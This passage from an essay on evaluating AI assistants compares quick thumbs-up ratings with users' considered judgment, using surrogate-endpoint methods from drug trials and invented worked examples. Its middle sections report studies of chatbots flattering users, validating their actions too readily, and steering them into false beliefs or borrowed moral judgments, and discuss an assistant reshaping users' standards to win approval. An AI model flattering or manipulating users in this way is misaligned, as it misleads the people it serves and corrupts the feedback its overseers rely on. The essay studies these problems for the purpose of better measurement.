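In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the preferences of the system's designers to more cases than the designers have time to judge. The target is what the designers would say, and they may overrule any rating they disagree with. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly by whether they agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of cases.

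Raters can also supply evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether it finds a lyric offensive. For a fact, the team wants raters with relevant knowledge, and agreement between them is a good sign. For a community's views, it wants a representative sample, and disagreement is part of what it is measuring. If 60% of people find the lyric offensive, the target is that percentage, which a majority vote would discard.

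Under the authority model, a representative group decides the matter, somewhat like a small legislature, and the developer has reason to comply even when it thinks the group chose badly. Coyne recommends this model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Checking the group's decision against the designers' answers would be a mistake, because the group's role is to settle the question.

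The raters' role determines whose judgment needs improving. If raters extend the designers' views, the extra time and information should go to the designers. Expert help works well when the raters' role is to provide factual evidence, but when a group holds authority, experts can only inform it, not replace it. Combining roles carelessly can defeat both purposes, as when a company recruits raters to represent the public and then removes those who disagree with its staff. Coyne therefore recommends splitting ratings into separate qualities and collecting each in its own way. For the loan, a lawyer could check the claims about written agreements, the company could set the tone through its policy, and the woman herself could judge whether the advice served her. Her role doesn't fit any of the three neatly. She provides evidence about her own interests, but most people would also give her some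 authority over her own life, and that authority doesn't depend on her representing anyone.

### A full specification for personal advice

Drug trials need the same precision. In 2020 the International Council for Harmonisation, which issues common guidance for drug regulators, introduced a framework based on the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect a trial is designed to estimate. An estimand has five attributes. A company deciding whether to release a new version of an assistant that gives personal advice might define them as follows.

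| Attribute | Specification |
|---|---|
| Population | Conversations in which an adult asks for advice on a personal decision about family, relationships, work or money. Each user contributes the first such conversation after joining the trial. Emergencies go to a separate safety review. |
| Treatment | The new version or the current one. Chance decides which version a user gets, and the user keeps it for four weeks. |
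| Outcome | After four weeks the user rereads the conversation, then reads a one-page brief with the best points for and against the advice, by a counsellor who doesn't know which version gave it. The user answers on a five-point scale: "Knowing what you know now, was this a good answer to give you at the time?" |
| Summary measure | The percentage of users choosing either of the top two points, new version minus current version. |
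| Intervening events | The rules below, which the team fixes before the trial starts. |

The outcome combines time, information, some expert help and, for many users, experience. It leaves out discussion, mainly to protect privacy. The population includes only each user's first conversation because enjoying one version might lead people to ask about different or more trivial decisions later, and the two arms would no longer be comparable.

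Intervening events happen after the trial begins and either change what the outcome means or prevent there from being one. Here, the most common is the user ignoring the advice. The team counts the rating anyway, which the guidance calls a treatment policy strategy, because being easy to ignore is one of the effects of an answer. Comparing only the users who followed the advice would be a mistake, since a pushier version might get more users, and different users, to follow its advice. Comparing only people who would have followed the advice from either version (a principal stratum) would avoid this problem, but the team can't directly observe who those people are.

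The team also counts the rating as usual if the user consults a friend or a lawyer. If a reviewer who doesn't know which version gave the advice finds that the advice led to serious harm, the team counts the case as a bad outcome whatever the user says, which is a composite strategy. If the user no longer has to decide, perhaps because the brother gets a bank loan, the team uses the user's verdict at that point, which is roughly the "while on treatment" strategy.

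Some users will keep talking to the assistant about the decision. The main analysis includes their verdicts like everyone else's, since that is how people use such a product. A second analysis could estimate what they would have said without the later conversations, but this hypothetical strategy depends on assumptions the team can't fully check against the data. By contrast, a user who doesn't reply probably has a verdict that the team failed to collect. The team shouldn't assume that it resembles the verdicts of those who answered.

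Making the decision this way would be slow and labour-intensive. The team needs about 1,250 replies for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% at the usual 0.05 significance level. If each brief takes a counsellor 20 minutes, the trial takes more than 800 hours of work and delays the release by at least a month. A company might do this for a few major releases but is unlikely to do it for every prompt change, so it would want a surrogate.

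### Objections to the target

Reflection can make a mistake worse. The woman might spend the four weeks collecting reasons why lending the money was wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people can learn about such biases and correct for them, which seems optimistic given that result. A more practical remedy for order effects in a trial is to randomise the order of the points in the brief, which spreads the effects equally across both versions and lets the team measure them. Randomising does not correct for pride in one's own decisions. Where a question has a factual answer, the team should check the fact instead of asking people to reflect.

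A more serious worry for a developer is that the assistant may have shaped the later judgment. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which a chatbot takes over a user's judgment, and after four weeks of such conversations a user may judge the advice by the assistant's standards. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when judging it from their preferences at the end. On its own, that condition would be easy for a system to meet if it had changed the person's preferences to suit. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the two versions may influence their users by different amounts, and a difference in the later judgments could then reflect that influence rather than the quality of the advice.

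Partial remedies include asking users to write down, before they receive any advice, what they would count as a good result. The counsellor's brief adds an outside view. The team could also ask people who have never used the assistant to read the same conversations and briefs. If users prefer the new version and these readers prefer the old one, the team has reason to suspect that the new version is winning people over rather than helping them. But good advisers also change what people want, and no measurement can fully separate that from manipulation. The team has to decide which kinds of influence it accepts, and should list them in the specification.

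People also disagree after reflection. This matters little for personal advice, because users judge their own cases and the summary measure is a percentage, but it matters more when one answer must serve everyone. Under Rawls's 1951 conditions, if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest can't say, none of those judgments counts as considered. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests tracing the disagreement to the point where the two sides first diverged and asking whether either should revise its view. If neither should, both views may be equally justified. A developer in that position can report the split or hand the decision to a group with the authority to make it.

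Finally, there may be no settled verdict to find. In 1994 Sobel raised what is now called the "too many voices" objection to ideal-adviser theories. A person's outlook changes over the years, so there is a different fully informed self for each moment, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Rawls accepted that even one person might have no unique reflective equilibrium. In the most useful reply for present purposes, crazy88 and a co-author argue on LessWrong that a practical method only needs to be accurate enough for its job, whereas a theory of what is good for someone has to give an answer in every case.

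The four-week date in the specification is still somewhat arbitrary, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that endorsement depends on when one asks. A team can test how much the date matters by asking some users, chosen at random, after one week and others after three months. If the same version wins each time, the exact date is unimportant. If the winner changes, "considered judgment" is too vague to define the target, and the team has to choose between the short-term and long-term judgments.

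### How repeatable the target is

A well-defined verdict can still vary for no good reason. If a user rates the same conversation twice under the same conditions, having learned nothing in between, any difference between the ratings is noise. The correlation between two such ratings is the target's repeatability. It limits how good any surrogate can look:

observed correlation = correlation with the settled verdict × √repeatability

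The formula assumes that the noise in the considered rating is unrelated to the quick rating. With a repeatability of 0.6, even a perfect surrogate would correlate at only 0.77 with the considered rating. A quick rating with an observed correlation of 0.45 would correlate at 0.58 with the settled verdict, which is better but still far from perfect. With a repeatability of 0.2, no quick rating could have an observed correlation above 0.45, and it would be hard to tell an excellent surrogate from a mediocre one in a small study.

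Agreement with yes-or-no verdicts has a similar ceiling. Suppose the recorded verdict differs from the user's settled view 10% of the time, at random. Two considered verdicts on the same answer would then agree 82% of the time. A quick rating that always matched the settled view would agree with the recorded verdict 90% of the time, so a team could not meet a 95% agreement requirement.

Comparisons between versions are less affected. As with equally careless raters, a 10% error rate for both versions only shrinks the difference between them, in this case from five percentage points to four. The trial for the personal-advice assistant would need about 2,100 replies per version instead of 1,250, which is expensive but feasible. A larger sample would not help if one version had influenced its users' standards more than the other had.

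Discarding hesitant or unstable judgments, as Rawls did, would probably distort a validation study. The answers people hesitate over are likely to be the ones on which quick and considered verdicts differ, so leaving them out would make quick ratings look closer to considered judgment than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses critics of Rawls's rule who argue that it can add distortion instead of removing it. Averaging repeated ratings is safer. If one rating has a repeatability of 0.6, the average of two has 0.75, provided that users don't just remember and repeat their first answer.

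Noise is also easy to confuse with learning. Some of the people who changed their trust ratings in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues had since discovered something about the answer, as the realtor did. A team should therefore measure repeatability separately, by having a random subset of users give the same considered rating twice within a few days and asking them whether anything relevant happened in between.

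## Collecting quick and considered ratings of the same answers

To find out whether quick ratings predict considered judgment, a team needs to collect both kinds of rating on the same answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) uses about 3,000 votes by 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, on one set of answers, and 3,000 votes by ordinary users on another. Readers can compare AI judges with each group, but they can't tell whether the users would have agreed with the experts, because the two groups rated different answers.

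### A design for paired ratings

Suppose the company with the personal-advice assistant runs a paired study. As in the full trial, it randomly assigns each user a version, and users don't know which one they have.

Raters give the quick rating first, because they can't give a first impression after four weeks of thought. The quick rating should also be the one the company plans to rely on later. If that rating comes from a thumbs-up button that users can ignore, a pop-up asking for a score from one to five is a different surrogate, and its results are weak evidence about the button. To study both, the company can leave the button as it is, record who presses it and who doesn't, and show the pop-up in a random share of conversations.

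Before the first conversation, the company also fixes the date of the later rating, the wording of the question, the information users will see and how long it will wait for a reply, because improvised follow-ups tend to pick out unusual cases. If support staff ask for a second rating whenever a user complains, the second ratings will be lower than average even if no user changes their mind. The follow-up should show the conversation again, since people can't reassess an answer they have half forgotten, but hide the first rating.

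The company should follow up on a random sample of all conversations, including those the user never rated. Users leave most answers unrated, and a study of rated answers alone can only show whether a thumbs-up predicts considered judgment among users who give ratings. The decision to release a new version also affects users who don't.

Finally, some users, again chosen at random, should give only the later rating. Someone who remembers pressing thumbs-up may repeat that verdict four weeks later without much thought, an effect called anchoring. Quick ratings would then look like good predictors partly because they had influenced the later ratings.

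Suppose quick approval is four points higher for the new version than for the old one. Among users who rate only after four weeks, approval is four points lower for the new version, but among users who rate at both times, the later approval is only one point lower. Their first rating has probably influenced their second, so the team should trust the figure from the users who rated only after four weeks.

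This check needs a large study because the team is comparing two differences, each with its own noise. Detecting a five-point gap between them would take about 10,000 replies, four times as many as detecting a five-point difference between the versions. Most teams will be able to rule out only strong anchoring. A smaller study can show whether an early question makes people more generous or more critical in general, by comparing the overall level of later approval in the two groups. For example, one participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues said that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily chatbots affirm their users, and she became warier of praise.

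*RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment that used the central part of this design. People used an AI shopping assistant, decided whether to buy something and rated their satisfaction. The researchers then gave them the kind of information buyers learn in hindsight, and they rated their satisfaction again. An assistant trained on immediate ratings scored marginally higher on the first rating, with an average of 3.74, while one trained with hindsight scored significantly higher on the second (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). A team that collected only the first rating would have had a slight reason to choose the assistant that satisfied people less in hindsight.

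### Who answers and who disappears

Whether someone rates an answer depends partly on the answer and partly on how the product asks for feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback. They found that users often had trouble finding the feedback tools or understanding the wording, and that designers paid little attention to what users would get out of responding. People also have more reason to respond when something stands out. Anthropic warns that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably over-represent notably helpful and notably bad conversations.

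A bias that is the same for both versions would do limited harm to a comparison between them, but a new version can change who gives both the quick rating and the later one. In this invented example, dissatisfied users of the new version are more likely to give up on the product and ignore the follow-up email.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied after four weeks | 700 | 650 |
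| Satisfied users who reply | 420 | 390 |
| Dissatisfied users who reply | 180 | 140 |
| Approval among those who reply | 70% | 74% |

The new version is five points worse but appears almost four points better. A larger sample would make readers more confident in this wrong result without correcting it.

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the users who didn't reply. True approval of the new version then lies between 39%, if all of them were dissatisfied, and 86%, if all of them were satisfied. The width of that range equals the share of users who didn't reply, so the range is useful only when nearly everyone replies.

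A better option is to pick 100 of the 470 users who didn't respond at random and try much harder to reach them, by phoning them or offering payment. In the example, about 55 of the 100 would be satisfied. If the team assumes the same proportion among all 470, its estimate for the new version falls to the correct figure of 65%. This only works if nearly all of the 100 respond, so it is better to put more effort into reaching a few people than to send everyone a third reminder.

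### Eight people over two weeks

Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a browser extension called BITE. An AI model sorted each conversation into one of nine topics on which people might act, such as travel or job applications. Participants then saw a pop-up requesting ratings, which they could dismiss. A second request appeared when they opened a Gmail message on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. BITE captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and collected both sets of ratings, about 44 hours apart, for 71 of the 182.

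| Scale | Ratings changed | Raised | Lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

On all five scales, most changes were unfavourable to the chatbot (for harmfulness, this means a higher rating). But participants left their accuracy rating unchanged in 48 of the 71 conversations. Some changes were favourable. For example, one participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

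The p-values show how little independent evidence there is. If the 29 changes in clarity were independent, they would all go the same way by chance about once in 270 million tries. But the reported p-value is 0.068, which is what the usual approximation of the researchers' test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gives for just four changes in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that the researchers averaged each person's ratings before testing, which is the right approach, and that four people account for all 29 changes. For most purposes, then, the sample is eight people rather than 71 conversations.

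The missing pairs add more uncertainty. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 paired conversations, or 45%. The share across all 182 conversations could be anywhere from 18%, if trust would have fallen in none of the other 111, to 79%, if it would have fallen in all of them. No group rated only later, and the researchers can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias. The study shows that a team can collect paired ratings during everyday use, and it suggests why people revise them. It is too small to estimate how often they do, and it didn't compare two versions of a chatbot, so it doesn't test whether quick ratings pick the better one.

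### Approval of conversations that put judgment at risk

Sharma and colleagues had far more data, but they didn't have both quick and considered ratings of the same answers. Their January 2026 study of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead people to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. For instance, a user might ask whether a partner is manipulative and get a confident yes, or send a breakup message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

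The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three risks. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for borrowed moral judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for actions against the user's values in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each risk.

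More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, so the rates are rough. A grader that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation except the severe ones.

The approval analysis used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The riskier conversations had an above-average share of thumbs-up for all three risks and across subject areas, so the difference isn't just that people rate more generously when they discuss relationships than when they discuss code. Users in these conversations often ask for a verdict or a script and get one, so it is unsurprising that they are pleased. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and they might have liked it just as much.

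Approval fell well below average in conversations where users appeared to have acted against their values or taken on someone else's moral judgment. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and then told it that they should have trusted their own intuition. The ratings don't show quick approval turning into considered regret, because they come from different conversations rather than earlier and later ratings of the same one. The drop is also partly a result of how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just blamed a chatbot for a mistake is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

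Users who had adopted false beliefs were the exception. They kept giving above-average ratings, even though some appeared to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of those beliefs. This is probably the most important result for anyone designing a follow-up. A follow-up after four weeks would miss the problem if the user still held the false belief, because the considered rating would be as favourable as the quick one and just as mistaken.

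Trends in voluntary feedback can also mislead. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, even within the riskiest subject areas, but the researchers can't say how much of the increase is real. As models improve, fewer people have obvious failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the feedback even if they haven't become more common.

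Their experiment with a reward model had a more neutral result. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers hardly changed the share that took over the user's judgment. The researchers had chosen the 360 prompts from 3,600 candidates because they were especially likely to draw out such answers, so the test isn't representative of ordinary use. The AI grader was also noisy, sometimes giving different verdicts on answers that did not appear to differ, and the researchers note that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured. Still, the result is some evidence that signals based on human preferences don't all favour these answers the way raw thumbs-up ratings seem to. The reward model and the thumbs-up button are different surrogates, so a team should validate each separately.

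### How people rate flattery

Randomised experiments can show whether people really prefer an answer that flatters them, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants, on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or validate them too readily. In a separate test, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

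In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Without knowing that verdict, participants read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot randomly assigned to take their side or not.

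Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). That is modest for any one person, but easily large enough to decide a comparison between two versions of a product with many users. Where the researchers compared the chatbots on trust and willingness to return, participants also favoured the flattering one.

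Flattery also made participants surer that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by as much as 62% in the imagined disputes. They became less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 10% in the live chats and by up to 28% in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Making the tone warmer or more neutral, or telling participants that the advice came from a person, made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

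These experiments are good evidence that flattery raises quick ratings, but they don't directly test considered judgment. Participants rated the replies once, soon after reading them, and nobody asked them to rate the replies again after they'd had a chance to apologise. Willingness to make amends is also an imperfect measure of harm, because some participants in the live chats may have had nothing to apologise for. Those chats had no outside opinion on who was at fault, whereas the imagined disputes had the Reddit verdict.

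The comparison was also between endorsing and disapproving replies, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild support. Part of the gap in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. Either way, a version of a model that more often tells users they are wrong will tend to get lower quick ratings. Adding a follow-up a few weeks after the live-chat experiment would turn it into the missing paired study of quick and considered ratings.

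### Believed and measured speed

Even a judgment based on long experience can be wrong when the question has a factual answer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 software developers to do 246 tasks on large, established projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

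The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Considered judgment is supposed to benefit from experience using the tools on real work, but the developers had that experience and their estimate barely changed. A company that wants to know whether an assistant saves time should measure the time. The developers' belief may still be relevant to other questions, such as whether the tools made the work more pleasant.

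The slowdown itself is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup was probably larger.

The cause was selection, much like when dissatisfied users stop replying. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection worse. The trial therefore lost much of the work on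 which AI helped most, and random assignment couldn't correct for this because it protects a comparison only for the tasks that people submit and finish.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three wordings it used. A team could get quite different results from the same people by choosing the wording of its follow-up question after seeing the answers.

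These reports can't be compared with measured speed, but METR has some reasons to doubt the highest ones. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because knowing about the earlier trial corrected their estimates or made them too low.

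### Where quick ratings match careful ones

In other studies, quick raters did nearly as well as experts. Chatbot Arena is a website where the public compares answers from two AI models and votes for the better one. To check the votes, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and a much weaker model, Llama-2-13B, and others between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Experts who didn't know which model wrote which answer then checked the facts with a search engine and gave their own verdicts. This is close to a test of quick ratings against considered judgment, but it adds expertise, time and information all at once.

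Ordinary users agreed with the experts 72–83% of the time. For one pair of models, users agreed with one expert 73.8% of the time and with the other 83.1%, while the two experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time, so a user's vote was about as good a guide to an expert's verdict as the other expert's vote. For the other pair, the experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, and users were clearly less reliable guides. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer.

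This is encouraging for general chat, at least when the task is to choose between two answers to a question the user wrote. But the experts hadn't asked the questions themselves, and they never learned what happened to anyone who relied on an answer. So their verdicts are a reasonable target for factual questions but a weaker one for personal advice, such as whether to lend money to a brother.

Crowd raters did much worse in *Style Over Substance* (2023), which tested answers that differed in length and number of errors. Their ratings gave short, correct answers an Elo score of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a score of 955. That eight-point gap means crowd raters would prefer the correct answer about 51% of the time. Experts were good at spotting factual errors, though they missed some.

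The paper's section heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" seems too sweeping given the Chatbot Arena results. It is more plausible that quick raters do well when the better answer is visibly better and badly when the answers differ only in facts they would have to look up. Experts also favoured longer answers more strongly than the crowd did, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a sign of careless rating. Both groups struggled to notice spelling and grammar mistakes, which subject expertise might not help raters catch.

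The crowd's record is even weaker on text classification. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers and AI models with human coders on text-coding tasks from 14 research papers. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, crowd workers averaged 0.20 and AI models 0.33. Neither score is high, but the models came closer to the human coders than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers. Crowd workers and coders tended to find the same texts ambiguous, so disagreement among crowd workers might help a team decide which items need a careful second look. However, applying a researcher's category to a text is quite different from saying, as a user, whether an answer helped.

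Low agreement with an expert can also be the expert's fault. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) describes a study in which two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from AI. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the user and 0.69 on how well it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on endorsement (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). A team that suspected a chatbot of flattery would want to measure something close to endorsement. If it compared its users with a single expert, it could easily mistake the expert's inconsistency for poor judgment by the users. The team should have at least two experts independently rate some of the same answers before it decides how much agreement to expect.

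## Testing the ratings within one experiment

A team that collects quick and considered ratings in both arms of an experiment can check whether the quick rating accounts for the new version's effect on considered judgment. High agreement between the two ratings doesn't establish this, as an earlier example showed. Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989, and many later methods adapt it or address its faults.

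### Prentice's definition and criteria

Under Prentice's definition, a test for no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true endpoint. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, put this in symbols. S is the surrogate, T is the true endpoint, Z is the arm, and f(S | Z) is the distribution of S within an arm:

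f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

Thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot can stand in for considered judgment only if any change to the chatbot that affects either one also affects the other.

Checking this directly would take many experiments, so Prentice proposed criteria that researchers can test in one trial. He wrote them for the rate at which patients reach an event such as death, as Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, but statisticians now usually give them in a more general form:

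1. The intervention affects the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
2. The intervention affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among cases with the same surrogate value, the true endpoint doesn't depend on the arm: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. The surrogate has to "capture", in Prentice's word, any relationship between the treatment and the true endpoint. If two users both gave a thumbs-up, knowing which version each used should not help predict what they will think in four weeks.

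### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 users try each version of an assistant, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and later say whether they endorse the answer. The figures are invented.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers liked at once | 500 | 700 |
| Liked answers endorsed later | 400 (80%) | 560 (80%) |
| Answers disliked at once | 500 | 300 |
| Disliked answers endorsed later | 200 (40%) | 120 (40%) |
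| All answers endorsed later | 600 (60%) | 680 (68%) |

All four criteria hold. The new version raises both thumbs-up and endorsement, users endorse liked answers more often than disliked ones, and the endorsement rate at each rating is the same in both arms. The whole gain therefore comes from moving answers out of the disliked group and into the liked one:

effect on endorsement = effect on thumbs-up × (80% − 40%) = 20 points × 0.4 = 8 points

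This product is zero only if the new version doesn't change the rating or the rating doesn't predict endorsement. That is why a rating with two values that meets the criteria also meets Prentice's definition.

They would also have caught the problem in the earlier invented example, where the two verdicts agreed 90% of the time in both arms. Users endorsed 93% of the answers they had liked from the old system, but only 89% of those they had liked from the new one. For disliked answers, the endorsement rate fell from 20% to 5%.

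With more than two ratings, the guarantee disappears. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed artificial data to demonstrate this, which could describe a three-point rating of a chatbot:

| Rating | Endorsed later, either version | Share of old answers | Share of new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Fair | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Good | 80% | 30% | 50% |

The last three criteria hold, but users endorse 56% of answers from both versions. The new version has only divided opinion. A team that tracked the share of "good" ratings would see a rise of 20 points and ship a version that was no better. The average rating would correctly show no improvement here, but only because endorsement rises by equal steps from one rating to the next.

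The fourth criterion alone therefore ensures that any effect on considered judgment will show up in the ratings, but a team wants to infer effects on considered judgment from effects on the ratings. Healthcare Economist quotes a paper by Berger that makes the same point about drugs and describes the opposite belief as popular.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Few surrogates capture an effect completely, so Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed measuring how much of it they capture:

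proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ total effect)

The total effect is the difference between the arms on the true endpoint. The adjusted effect is the difference between the arms among cases with the same surrogate value. In the worked example, the adjusted effect is zero, so the proportion is 1.

Now suppose the new version also cites its sources, which users ignore at first but appreciate later. Endorsement is five points higher for both liked and disliked answers, at 85% and 45%. Overall endorsement rises to 73%, so the total effect is 13 points and the proportion explained is 1 − 5/13, or about 0.62.

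If the new version instead leaves out warnings that users later wish they had read, endorsement might be five points lower at each rating. Endorsement would then rise only to 63%, a total effect of three points. The "proportion" would be 1 − (−5/3), or about 2.7, although a true proportion can't exceed 1. The rise in thumbs-up still adds eight points, but the missing warnings subtract five, and eight is about 2.7 times the remaining three. If the missing warnings subtracted more than eight points, endorsement would fall while thumbs-up rose, which is the surrogate paradox.

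A proportion near 1 can also be misleading. Suppose users endorse 83% of the new version's liked answers and 33% of its disliked ones. Total endorsement is still 68%, and the average adjusted effect is about zero because the gain at one rating cancels out the loss at the other. But the fourth criterion fails at both ratings. Freedman and colleagues therefore first test whether the adjusted effect differs between surrogate values, and use a single figure only if they find no sign of a difference.

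One test of the method used a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Over an average of 7.4 years, 6.9% of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 8.8% on placebo. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year halved the drug's estimated effect, so the proportion explained was 0.50. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so even a trial of this size, with almost 300 events, could show only that cholesterol explained some of the benefit.

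The share of an effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds. They note that the data often can't show which scale is right.

### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs thought that the "proportion explained" mixed up two questions, and proposed a separate measure for each. One is the relative effect, which is the effect on the true endpoint divided by the effect on the surrogate. In the worked example it is 8/20, or 0.4. If the ratio stays the same, a later version that gains ten points in thumbs-up should gain about four in endorsement.

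The adjusted association measures how strongly the surrogate predicts the true endpoint for individual cases in the same arm. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is an odds ratio, which would be infinite for a perfect surrogate. In the worked example, the odds that a user endorses an answer are 4 to 1 for a liked answer and 2 to 3 for a disliked one, so the odds ratio is 6.

| | Worked example | New version adds 5 points | New version removes 5 points |
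|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in thumbs-up | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Rise in endorsement | 8 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Proportion explained | 1 | 0.62 | 2.7 |
| Relative effect | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Odds ratio in the new arm | 6.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

The odds ratio hardly differs between the three cases, although the new version is worth more than four times as much in one as in another. A team that knew only how well thumbs-up predicted later endorsement could not tell these cases apart. (The table gives relative effects in percentage points. Buyse and Molenberghs used log odds, which would make the first figure 0.41.)

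They illustrated their measures with a trial of interferon in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The surrogate was a loss of at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true endpoint was a loss of at least three by one year. Interferon was harmful, roughly doubling the odds of both. The adjusted association was strong, with an odds ratio of 18.5 (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8), and the relative effect was 0.94, which looks nearly ideal. But the interval for the relative effect ran from 0.20 to 3.15, so the effect at one year could have been anywhere from a fifth to about three times the effect at six months. The proportion explained was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

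Quick ratings are likely to produce the same pattern. Every user in a study adds information about the adjusted association, so a few hundred pairs can measure it fairly well. But the relative effect depends on the difference between the arms, which is usually small and noisy. One experiment also gives only one such ratio, so finding out whether it holds for other changes requires pooling evidence from many experiments.

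### Weaknesses of the adjusted comparison

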